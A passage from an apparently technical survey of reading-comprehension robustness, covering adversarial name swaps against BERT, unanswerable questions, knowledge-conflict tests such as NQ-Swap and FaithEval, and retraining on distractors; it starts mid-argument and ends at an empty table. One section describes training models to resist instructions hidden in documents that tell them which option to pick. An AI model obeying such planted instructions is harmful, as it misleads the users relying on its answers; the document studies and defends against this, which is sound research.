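If a model relies on type matching, "when" and "where" questions should be easier to attack than "what" questions, which give less guidance about the type of answer. Welbl and colleagues found that "what" questions made up 42.1% of the questions they could attack by swapping names and 56.4% of those they could not. They suggest that the model had to use more of the wording in "what" questions because it could not rely on the answer's type alone.

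This fits type matching but is only indirect evidence for it. The comparison does not control for the number of suitable names in the passage, which affects a type matcher more than the question word does. "What" questions may also contain fewer names to swap. The Fort Caroline question begins with "what", and the model could have matched the word "renamed" rather than the answer type. The attack shows that BERT did not use the swapped name properly, but several shortcuts that don't depend on names could explain that failure.

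Vulnerable questions were also slightly longer, at 12.3 words and punctuation marks compared with 11.1, and the model had been less confident in its original answers to them (72.9% on average, compared with 83.8%). The success condition may explain part of the difference in confidence, because an edit must raise the model's confidence to succeed. If the model starts at 99%, its confidence can rise by only one percentage point, compared with 40 if it starts at 60%. A very confident model could therefore keep its old answer after every edit and still count as hard to attack.

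Questions about countries and cities were especially vulnerable. Welbl and colleagues suggest that language models represent the names of such places with similar numbers, which would make them hard to tell apart. If so, the models fail more because they confuse one place with another than because they ignore part of the question.

### A worst case is not an average

The 54.7% is the share of questions for which the search found at least one successful edit among thousands of attempts, not the chance that a random name swap will fool the model. If each edited version of every question had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a search through 7,680 versions would succeed on 1 − 0.9999⁷⁶⁸⁰ ≈ 54% of questions, even though a single edit would almost never work.

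BERT's weakness was fairly common, since a single round with η = 32 succeeded on 34% of questions. The largest budget raised the success rate only to 54.7%, whereas it would have reached nearly 100% if every question were equally vulnerable. Some questions must therefore have been easy to attack, while on others the attack failed even after thousands of edits.

The search counts only edits that raise the model's confidence, so it is little help in estimating how often BERT would keep its old answer after a random swap. That rate could be higher than the attack suggests. To estimate it, a designer would make one random valid edit per question and count the unchanged answers. The resulting average would show how often to expect the failure on edits of that kind, while the search shows whether there is a failure someone could exploit.

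### Whether newer models notice

Some current language models rarely answer SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) tested five models on 10,000 development questions, about half of them unanswerable. Without training on the dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 had an EM of 85.21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.66, close to the 86.8 reported for people on the hidden test set. These two models answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions. The three open models answered 29% to 51% of them, but after training on SQuAD 2.0, the best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an EM of 94.24.

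Many of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels in the dataset. Sekharan and colleagues used another language model to judge, from the passage alone, whether answers to supposedly unanswerable questions were correct. It accepted more than 90% of those from Claude and Gemini. The judge might make the same mistakes as the models, and Sekharan and colleagues do not treat its judgments as proof that the labels are wrong. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 unanswerable questions from the same development set in 2018, they found that 7 had an answer. If that share holds throughout the set, a perfect reader would answer about 7% of the unanswerable questions and be marked wrong, a rate not far below that of the two models. The dataset can no longer distinguish the best models from a careful human reader. Because its questions are fixed, it also cannot show how well a search like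 Welbl and colleagues' would work against those models.

Even when a model answers an unanswerable question, its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) may indicate that information is missing. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for such a signal in two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They averaged each model's activations over answerable questions and over unanswerable ones, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Classifying new examples by how far they lay in that direction identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. The models abstained on a smaller share of these questions, even when the prompt told them they could abstain.

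Adding enough of the direction to the models' activations made them abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer without sufficient evidence. On datasets it had not been derived from, the direction found only 7.4% fewer unanswerable questions on average, which suggests that it captured more than the habits of one dataset's question writers. Some unchanged answers may therefore come from a tendency to reply rather than from a failure to compare the question with the passage, and the behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two. Wrong labels were a problem here too, occurring in 26% of the failures that Lavi and colleagues examined.

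Reasoning before answering does not reliably help models abstain when a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Most of the datasets do not test reading comprehension, but some use matched pairs. For maths and science problems, the researchers kept the final question and deleted all the information before it, so a model that gave a definite answer had to make up what was missing.

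Models do worse when the evidence is spread over several documents. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used controlled edits to create flawed contexts and tested whether more than 30 models would refuse to answer. Even leading models refused correctly less than half the time on tasks with several documents, and neither size nor longer reasoning improved the results. Some models were overconfident and others too cautious. The low scores measure more than overstability, because Muhamed and colleagues found that noticing a flaw and identifying its type are separate skills.

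## Replacing the answer in the passage

Editing the passage instead of the question also lets a designer test models that cannot abstain. If the gold answer is a name, replacing it throughout the passage with another name of the same type creates a new gold answer for the same question. A model that takes its answer from the passage should give the new name, while a model that relies on facts it learned in training will give the old one.

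### How the substitution test works

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built the best-known version, which later studies call NQ-Swap. They started from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. A program edits each example in three steps:

1. Check that the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and drop the question if it is not.
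2. Pick a replacement at random from the dataset's other answers of the same type.
3. Replace every mention of the old answer in the passage.

For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the edited passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. The new gold answer is Taiwan, but a model answered "Germany".

The replacements are sometimes clumsy. Longpre and colleagues asked people to highlight the answer in 80 to 100 original passages and 80 to 100 edited ones. People chose the gold answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of the edited ones, so up to about a tenth of the edits may be invalid. In one failure, the program replaced "The Crazy Chicken" with "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

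Language models can now make smoother replacements. In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) had GPT-4o-mini swap the answer and adjust any wording that depended on it. They then kept only the edits for which a model gave the new answer and that answer was more predictable with the edited passage than without it. This filter makes sense for producing training data, but in a test it would remove the cases where the model still gives its old answer.

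### How often models fell back on memory

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model that generates its answers word by word. They trained it on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, and counted only questions that it had answered correctly before the edit. If *p*ₒ is the share of edited passages for which the model gives the old answer and *p*ₛ the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

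M = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) quotes one of these results as 17% old answers and 47% new ones, so the ratio of old answers to the two combined is 17/64 ≈ 27%. This ratio leaves out the other 36% of replies, which matched neither name. Some of those were essentially right, such as "Amsterdam" where the substitute was "New Amsterdam", but in a sample of 40, the model had made up nearly half.

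Three further results support the idea that the ratio measures memory. It was 27.1% on development questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, but 1.5% on the rest. On familiar questions, it rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was also higher for models whose training passages were less relevant, which would have taught them that the passage often did not help.

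A model can have a low ratio and still read poorly. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is uninformative when the model never learned the original answer, because it then has no remembered answer to give. The ratio was also close to zero for a RoBERTa model that had to copy its answer from the passage, and so could not return a name that the passage didn't contain. That model still gave neither the old nor the new answer at least 15% of the time.

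### Why a word matcher passes

Replacing the answer in the passage detects models that answer from memory and very little else. A model that only matches words still passes, as in the Oslo example, because the words around the name stay the same.

A language model may not even need to match words to give the new answer. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that, across 26 models, sentences became more probable as replies simply because they were in the prompt, even when they were false. For example, putting "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" made models more likely to reply with the sentence about Paris. The effect was weaker in larger models, and a rise in probability need not change the answer. Still, some of the new names that models give in a substitution test could come from this tendency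 to copy.

### Changing the verb instead of the name

Chen and colleagues tried edits that a model should fail on if it only matches words. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that reads up to 100 retrieved passages at once. One question is "When was the last time the Bills won their division?", and the passage contains "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East". A program finds the main verb of each sentence that contains the answer, then either changes the verb by rule or has a language model replace it.

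The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model kept its originally correct answer. It covers only questions for which the program could edit every sentence that contained the answer.

| Edit | Edited text | One passage | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | the 1995 Bills did not win | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| Modal verb | the 1995 Bills might win | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Future tense | the 1995 Bills will win | 90.7 | 86.9 |
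| Rewritten verb | the 1995 Bills lost | 87.0 | 84.7 |

The figures were even higher, between 82% and 94%, when some of the sentences kept their original wording, but in those cases the model may have relied on an unedited sentence.

Not all of these unchanged answers are mistakes. Chen and colleagues treat every edit as removing the answer, but a reader who sees "the 1995 Bills will win the AFC East" could reasonably still answer 1995. A language model filling the gap may also choose a synonym of the original verb. The reading-comprehension model was not trained to abstain, so after "did not win" it still had to return something, and 1995 may have been the best guess available. Negation, the clearest of the four edits, changed the model's answer most often.

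### Ignoring the edit or remembering the fact

Two explanations fit the high figures. The model may have ignored the verb and taken the year next to "Bills" and "AFC East", or it may have remembered that the answer was 1995. Both lead to the same reply after a negation. They come apart when the year changes too:

| Sentence in the passage | Gold answer | Model that ignores the verb | Model that answers from memory |
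|---|---|---|---|
| The 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East | No answer | 1995 | 1995 |
| The 1936 Bills won the AFC East | 1936 | 1936 | 1995 |
| The 1936 Bills did not win the AFC East | No answer | 1936 | 1995 |

Chen and colleagues made the first two kinds of edit, but the two sets of questions were not identical. When they replaced the answer in all 100 passages, the model gave the old answer only 2.4% of the time and the new one 64.5%. If the old answers after the verb edits had come from memory alone, the model should have given many more old answers here, so most of those after the verb edits must have depended on the old name still being in the text.

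The low figure also qualifies Longpre and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of passages used in training. The text contained the answer for 89% of questions with 100 passages and 49% with one, so a model trained with 100 could rely on the text more often. The memorisation ratio was 3.6% for the version with 100 passages and 14.1% for a version trained and tested with one.

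Memory may still have added to the effect of the verb edits. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the model gave the old answer 52% of the time and the new one 25%. They conclude that the model used memory to choose when the passages were evenly split. However, on questions whose answers were not in the training set, the model still picked the old answer in 62% of the cases where it chose one of the two, compared with 71% on the other questions, so recalling training answers explains only part of the preference. After a negation, "1995" is both in the passage and in memory, and the name swap can't show how much each contributes.

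The third row of the table would settle this, because a model that answers "1936" when given a sentence in which the 1936 team did not win can't have remembered that answer. Invented facts also rule out memory. Schlegel and colleagues' football reports were computer-generated, so the models couldn't have remembered who scored, yet they mostly treated "almost" as if it were absent. This makes it more likely that Chen and colleagues' model also ignored the verb. Another control is to remove the evidence, as Zhang and colleagues do to measure leakage, but a correct answer could still be a guess if there are few plausible answers.

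### FaithEval: passages that argue for a false answer

A swapped name may look odd next to the facts around it. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of made-up evidence for a false answer. They took multiple-choice questions from school science exams and picked one of the wrong options at random as the new gold answer. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, GPT-4o wrote that wood is magnetic, citing scientific observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

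The test has about 1,000 such questions. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave the scientifically correct answer to 96.3% of them. With the false passage, it chose the option the passage supports only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. The gap between GPT-4o's two scores suggests that knowing the science interfered with following the passage, but it doesn't measure a loss of ability, because the two scores count different answers as correct. The second score also doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were scientifically correct, which would be direct evidence that the model answered from memory.

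A high score on FaithEval is not good evidence of reading either. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that picks the option whose words best match the passage. The rule scored 61.4%, and the six language models they tested averaged 63.6%.

### Does following altered passages cost accuracy on ordinary ones?

A model could do well on altered passages by always following the text, so *Accept or Repair* also scores ordinary passages. Its main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and four sizes of Qwen3, which range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and run without their reasoning mode. On the same Natural Questions items, the models averaged an F1 of 76.0 with the original passages and 56.9 with the swapped ones. Some of that 19-point gap will come from invalid swaps, since people in Longpre and colleagues' check also chose the gold answer 9 points less often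 when the passage was swapped.

Several methods try to make models follow the passage without retraining them. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the passage at each step and scores every possible next word *y* as

(1 + γ) log P(*y* | passage, question) − γ log P(*y* | question)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. This favours words that the passage made more likely. The formula has an obvious weakness when passage and memory agree. Suppose γ = 1 and the right answer, "111", has a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.5 without it, while a wrong answer, "two", has 0.2 and 0.05. Without the logarithms, the scores are 0.6²/0.5 = 0.72 and 0.2²/0.05 = 0.8, so the wrong answer wins. These probabilities are invented, but the method did make this very mistake on a question about how many basketball games in a row a university team had won.

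The table gives average scores for the six models. The last two columns show the change from ordinary answering, in points. The altered passages come from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, and the ordinary passages come from the original Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA.

| Method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering | 56.9 | 63.6 | | |
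| Prompt to use only the passage | 60.3 | 64.8 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 73.7 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| Both of these together | 64.7 | 75.1 | +9.6 | −3.6 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 65.2 | 80.4 | +12.5 | +2.3 |

Stronger correction reduced accuracy on ordinary passages, but this loss can be avoided. Lee and colleagues' method, Accept-or-Repair, keeps the model's normal answer if it appears in the passage. Otherwise it generates up to two replacements, using context-aware decoding and a related method, and prefers one that appears in the passage. It also rejects a replacement that matches the model's answer without the passage if the passage supports a different one. When a passage dated Irish independence to 1971, a model answered 1922. That year was not in the passage, so the method replaced it with 1971. The method also improved average scores for larger models, by 7.7 points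 for Qwen3-32B and 9.3 for Llama-3.1-70B.

These gains show that a system can follow altered passages without doing worse on ordinary ones, but they aren't evidence of better comprehension, because the check that produces them is a form of word matching and would accept any wrong name that appears in the text. On ordinary passages, about 15% of the answers the check accepted had an F1 below 0.5.

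### Which answer is correct when the passage is false?

All these scores rest on the assumption that the model should follow the passage. But a model that answers "Germany" after reading that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 has correctly answered the question as most people would mean it, and may have detected the error and disregarded it. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) treat what a model should do in such a conflict as a separate question. When Longpre and colleagues replaced numbers or dates with names, which makes nonsense of the passage, their model kept the old answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, and they acknowledge that this may have been reasonable.

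The gold answer therefore depends on the instruction, and so does the validity of the edit. The answer is Taiwan if the user asks what the passage states, but Germany if the user wants to know whom the United States fought. The human checks don't settle which answer is correct, because asking people to highlight an answer in the passage already commits them to following the passage.

Ming and colleagues told their models to use "only the information provided in the context", so GPT-4o's 47.5% is harder to excuse as a sensible correction of the passage. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the wording. Their standard prompt asks the model to answer "using the passage", while a stricter one asks it to use only the passage, "even if the passage contradicts what you know". On NQ-Swap, the stricter prompt raised F1 from 56.9 to 60.3, still far below the 76.0 that the models reached with the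 original passages. Unclear instructions thus seem to explain only a small part of the gap for these models. Averaged over altered and ordinary passages, the stricter prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 3.8 points but lowered that of the smallest Qwen3 model by 1.0.

Telling models to look out for problems can make them less accurate on ordinary passages. For another of their tasks, Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the text contained conflicting information or several answers. With that instruction, accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

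Following an edited passage can also be more worrying than ignoring it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the results as stated, even for heroin or mustard gas. One reasoned that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. No model knows anything about the made-up words, so they serve as a control, and the models treated toxic substances in much the same way. The models answered "uncertain" more often without the trial reports, so they had relevant knowledge that they set aside. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. Even with it, replacing the real treatment raised no model's average rate of "uncertain"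 answers by 13 percentage points or more.

These models followed absurd evidence, while GPT-4o often did not follow false science. The wording of the questions may partly explain this difference. Mo and colleagues' questions begin "Given these studies", which makes them questions about what the studies found, and on that reading the models were right. The school science questions are about the world. Mo and colleagues say it is unclear where a model should stop relying on its evidence.

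Scoring is also difficult because the most helpful reply may mention both answers. *Context-DPO* (2024) counts a reply as following the passage only if it gives the new answer without denying it or mentioning the original one. This rule rightly excludes "It was Germany, not Taiwan", but it also excludes "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States actually fought Germany", which clearly comes from a model that has read the passage. Language models used as graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade, relying on what they remember instead of the text they are given. Lee and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to judge answers only against the gold answers, but it still rejected 35% of NQ-Swap answers that were identical to the gold answer, while Gemma-4-31B rejected 0.5%.

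A test designer could distinguish a model's ability from its default behavior by asking each question twice, once about what the passage states and once about what is true. A model that answers "Taiwan" and then "Germany" has used the passage and kept it separate from its own knowledge. A model that answers "Germany" both times has failed to use the passage despite a clear instruction to do so.

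## Training experiments: planted shortcuts and retraining on edited examples

Asking the same question in two ways can show whether a model used the passage, but not which rule it followed to find the answer or why it learned that rule. Several rules could usually explain a wrong answer after an edit, as in the football reports. A shortcut can also come from several sources, such as the dataset, the design of the network or the text used in earlier training.

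Researchers can separate some of these causes by controlling the training data. For example, they can train two copies of a network on sets of questions that differ only in how often a shortcut works. If the copies make different errors, and repeated runs give the same result, the data must be the cause. Researchers can also add edited examples to the training set and see which failures disappear.

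### Three shortcuts in competition

Shinoda and colleagues used this approach to compare three rules, based on answer position, word matching and type matching. They trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that all three rules can solve, so the training set favoured none of them. They then tested the models on questions that only one rule can solve.

Throughout training, on both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models did best on questions that only the position rule solves. Their scores on these questions rose steeply in the first few hundred training steps (a step is one update of the network). Differences in difficulty between the groups of questions are unlikely to explain the higher scores, since Ko and colleagues' BERT, after training on all of SQuAD, did equally well on first-sentence questions and the rest.

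The models had learned a mixture of the three rules, not just the position rule. They did better on questions that only word matching or only type matching solves than on questions that none of the rules solves. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions that none of the rules solves. The two networks have the same architecture but differ in their earlier training on general text, so that training seems to affect how heavily a model relies on shortcuts.

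For multiple-choice questions, Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts, word overlap and the presence of a word that is unusually common in correct options, which in RACE is "and". Models relied on word overlap early in training but relied more on the common word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models can detect overlap from the start but need hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" predicts the correct option.

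To measure how easy each rule is to learn, they gave a model the training questions in portions. At each stage the model trained on all the portions so far and then predicted the answers in the next one. The total cost in bits is

L = Σ −log₂ P(*y* | *x*)

where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gave to the gold answer *y* before training on that example. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. A lower total means that the model learned the task from fewer examples. The table shows the totals, in thousands of bits, for sets of questions that only one rule can solve.

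| Rule that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Position was the easiest rule to learn in three of the four columns, and on Natural Questions its measured difficulty was little more than half that of the others. In the fourth column, RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching was easier to learn.

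Shortcuts that are easier to learn may also be easier to prevent. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share that a given shortcut could not solve. For answer position, the model did equally well on questions the shortcut could and could not solve once 70% of the training questions had their answer outside the first sentence. SQuAD's natural share is 68%, which may be why Ko and colleagues found no position bias after ordinary training. For word matching and type matching, the model did better on the questions the shortcut could solve at almost every share. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of training questions is not enough to prevent these two shortcuts. However, a question that repeats the passage's wording is easier for any reader, so some gap would remain even in a model that didn't use word matching.

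### How easy questions hold back harder skills

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed most of this difference in difficulty by making two versions of each question: a hard one that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase, and an easy one that it can also answer with a shortcut. One hard version asks "When did Luther graduate?" about a passage in which he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. The easy version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so the model only needs to find a year.

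They built two datasets from SQuAD in this way:

- For type matching, a program reworded each question by translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. It kept the question if no more than a quarter of its main words still appeared in the sentence with the answer. The easy version removes every sentence that contains a rival answer of the same type. This gave 7,072 pairs.
- For word matching, the program reworded the sentence with the answer instead. The hard version contains only the reworded sentence, while the easy version also keeps the original, which shares at least three quarters of the question's main words. This gave 8,514 pairs.

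In a hand check, 76 of 80 questions were answerable. The shortcut worked for 36 of 40 easy versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard versions required the paraphrase.

Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF and BERT with different shares of easy questions. On the type-matching dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions fell from 69 when all the training questions were hard to 55 when 90% were easy. Its score on easy test questions stayed fairly steady. BERT showed the same trend, and so did both models on the word-matching dataset. BiDAF could answer the Luther question after training on hard questions alone, but not when more than 70% of the training questions were easy. BiDAF could therefore learn the harder skill, and how well it did so depended on the training data.

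Some of the loss may reflect less training on hard questions. The total number of training questions was fixed at 6,306, so when 90% were easy, only about 630 were hard. Training on those 630 alone would have shown how much adding the easy questions hurt performance.

The course of training supports the view that easy questions actively hinder learning on hard ones. When 90% of the training questions were easy, BiDAF quickly reached an F1 of about 85 on easy test questions, but its score on hard ones barely moved for the next 800 steps. When only 10% were easy, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the hard questions. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error. Lai and colleagues argue that once a shortcut answers most of the questions, the remaining errors have too little weight to push the network toward a better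 method.

BERT also learned the shortcut in fewer training steps and with fewer units. It reached an F1 of 90 on easy training questions after 250 steps and on hard ones after 350. When Lai and colleagues blocked part of its last layer, it needed 96 working units to reach an F1 of 91 on the easy questions but 384 on the hard ones.

### Planted shortcuts in language models

Large language models are pretrained on far more text, so a small biased dataset might affect them less. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested this with three Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted a pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples for a task of answering questions about passages. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, with DPO and KTO, which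 train it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones.

The table shows average accuracy in percent with the regularity in 10% and then 90% of the training examples.

| Planted regularity | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
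| Answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Every correct answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

The word and date regularities did little harm, perhaps because an unnecessary date doesn't make a correct reply wrong. The position regularity lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 12 points, and even the largest model fell from 45.2% to 34.4%. This is consistent with how readily the smaller networks learned answer position. But Shuieh and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for answers early and late in the passage, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had learned to skip the beginning. The DPO and KTO models look more stable, but their training also used lower learning rates and one pass through the data instead of three, so they may have changed less because they learned less overall.

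Measuring only accuracy can miss most of a planted shortcut's effect. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) studied COCONUT, a method that trains a language model to do its intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. The researchers altered a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions so that C was the correct option in 75% of the training examples. Accuracy on the validation questions dropped only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%.

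### Retraining on distractors

If a model fails on distractors because its training data never contained any, adding some should help. Jia and Liang tested this with BiDAF by running the automatic steps of AddSent, without the crowdworkers' corrections, on every SQuAD training question. They trained one copy of the network from scratch on the original and edited examples together, and another on the originals alone.

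They also wrote a variant of the test, AddSentMod. It puts the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for questions about people. A model that had learned to compare the sentence with the question should do about equally well on both tests. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and AddSent |
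|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining added 35.6 points on AddSent, a near-perfect recovery, but only 4.9 on AddSentMod, a changed version of the test. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had mostly learned new shortcuts: ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the usual fake answers.

### Varying the position and the fake answers

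Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both of these clues from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage. It draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type, so no particular name marks a sentence as false. They trained a stronger descendant of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples contained distractors, and scored it on several versions of the test:

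| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent (end) | Beginning | Random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The second row repeats Jia and Liang's result with a better model. The third shows that varied distractors protected the model much more evenly but lowered its score on ordinary questions by about one point.

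The distractor's position affected the score more than the fake answers did. The model trained with AddSent lost 27.6 points when the distractor was moved to the beginning of the passage, and another 5.1 when the fake answers were also changed. In a separate comparison of models trained with randomly placed distractors, one trained on a fixed list of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the list changed, while one trained on varied answers lost 0.4.

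Wang and Bansal also predicted how the distractor's position in training would bias a model. They assumed that a network can learn how far the distractor usually is from the beginning and end of the passage. If the distractor is always the sixth sentence, it is often at or near the end, because SQuAD passages are usually short. A model trained this way should therefore score higher on AddSent, where the distractor comes last, than when the distractor comes first, and it did (77.73 against 64.42). For a model trained with the distractor always third, they predicted a smaller difference, and the scores were 75.47 and 72.79.

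They then gave the model an extra signal for each word, indicating whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it. With ordinary training, this raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60, because the model rarely needs the signal to answer SQuAD questions. When the model was trained on varied distractors, the signal raised the score from 76.95 to 78.91, and the drop in score on ordinary questions nearly disappeared. Both the signal and AddSent's antonyms came from WordNet, so the signal may help less against distractors from another source.

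Of the errors that remained on AddSent, 64% were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor, and a third took their answer from the distractor. Most of the original weakness was gone, at least for sentences of this kind. But every distractor in training and testing was a reworded copy of the question with something changed, so a model could have learned to recognise that style. To check, one could remove the original evidence, add a sentence in the same style that gives the correct answer, and see whether the model rejects that sentence. Schlegel and colleagues' models failed a similar check when they rejected true sentences that contained "almost".

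### Retraining language models on misleading text

The same mistake can easily recur. In *Zuse*, for example, Imam (2026) trained language models to choose between fixed options after reading a document. To make them resist instructions hidden in the document, Imam added notes to the training texts, each telling the model to pick a particular option. One model went from following such notes 37.6% of the time to 0.2%, but its accuracy was higher with the notes (81.7%) than without them (75.6%).

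An attack that gives no information about the answer should not improve accuracy, but these notes did give information. Every one named a wrong option, so the model could rule that option out. Imam then let some training notes name the correct option. In the new run, the model picked the named option 16.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% without a note, and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 71.9% under attack. This result looks worse but is a better measure of resistance. Imam's company sells the models, and the comparison used single training runs that also differed in another setting. Higher accuracy under attack is still a useful warning sign in distractor tests, because a model that does better with distractors has probably learned how the designer writes them.

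Training a model to resist one kind of misleading text often doesn't protect it against others. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) trained language models to answer from retrieved documents, some of which were distractors. Models trained on ordinary gold answers became more robust when distractors replaced four of the five relevant documents, but not necessarily when the number of documents rose from five to twenty or when the system stopped re-ranking documents by relevance. The training also didn't reliably help on new subjects.

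Models may learn more general skills from harder distractors. According to *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), training on maths problems with irrelevant statements made models more robust than training on clean problems. The most distracting statements worked best, including on problems unlike those in the training set. The maths problems have a controlled structure, though, so the result may not hold for ordinary passages.

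Some newer training sets vary the distractors deliberately, as Wang and Bansal did. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes prompts in which a marked block states which instruction to carry out and on which data. The training examples add one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data but keep the correct output the same, so a model that chooses an instruction by its position or commanding tone will often be wrong during training. Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct that contains both random and related distractors, the two kinds they compared in their *Lost in the Noise* benchmark. They checked that the training set did not overlap with the benchmark, but they generated the hardest distractors for both by the same procedure. A better benchmark score could therefore come partly from familiarity with that procedure,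 as BiDAF's did on AddSent.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input, aiming to change only the suspected shortcut feature. They then take a weighted average of the original model's predictions over the rewrites to reduce that feature's influence. The best version came close to models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. Someone must identify the shortcut first, and the right weights depend on the training data, so they can be estimated only under certain assumptions.

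### Retraining on questions that lose their answer

Label-changing edits can go into the training data too. To defend BERT against their name-swap attack, Welbl and colleagues trained it on SQuAD 2.0 questions with altered names, labelled as having no answer. The training objective was

L = L(Ω) + λ L(Ω′)

where Ω is the ordinary training data, Ω′ the edited questions and L the model's error on each. They set the weight λ to 0.25. In one version, called data augmentation, they swapped names at random. In the other, adversarial training, they searched for swaps that currently fooled the model.

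All figures in the table are percentages. The first column is the share of questions on which the largest attack succeeded, and the second is the same share when the attack used names that the defences had not used. The other columns are F1 scores on the ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions.

| Training | Attack succeeds | With new names | Answerable | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
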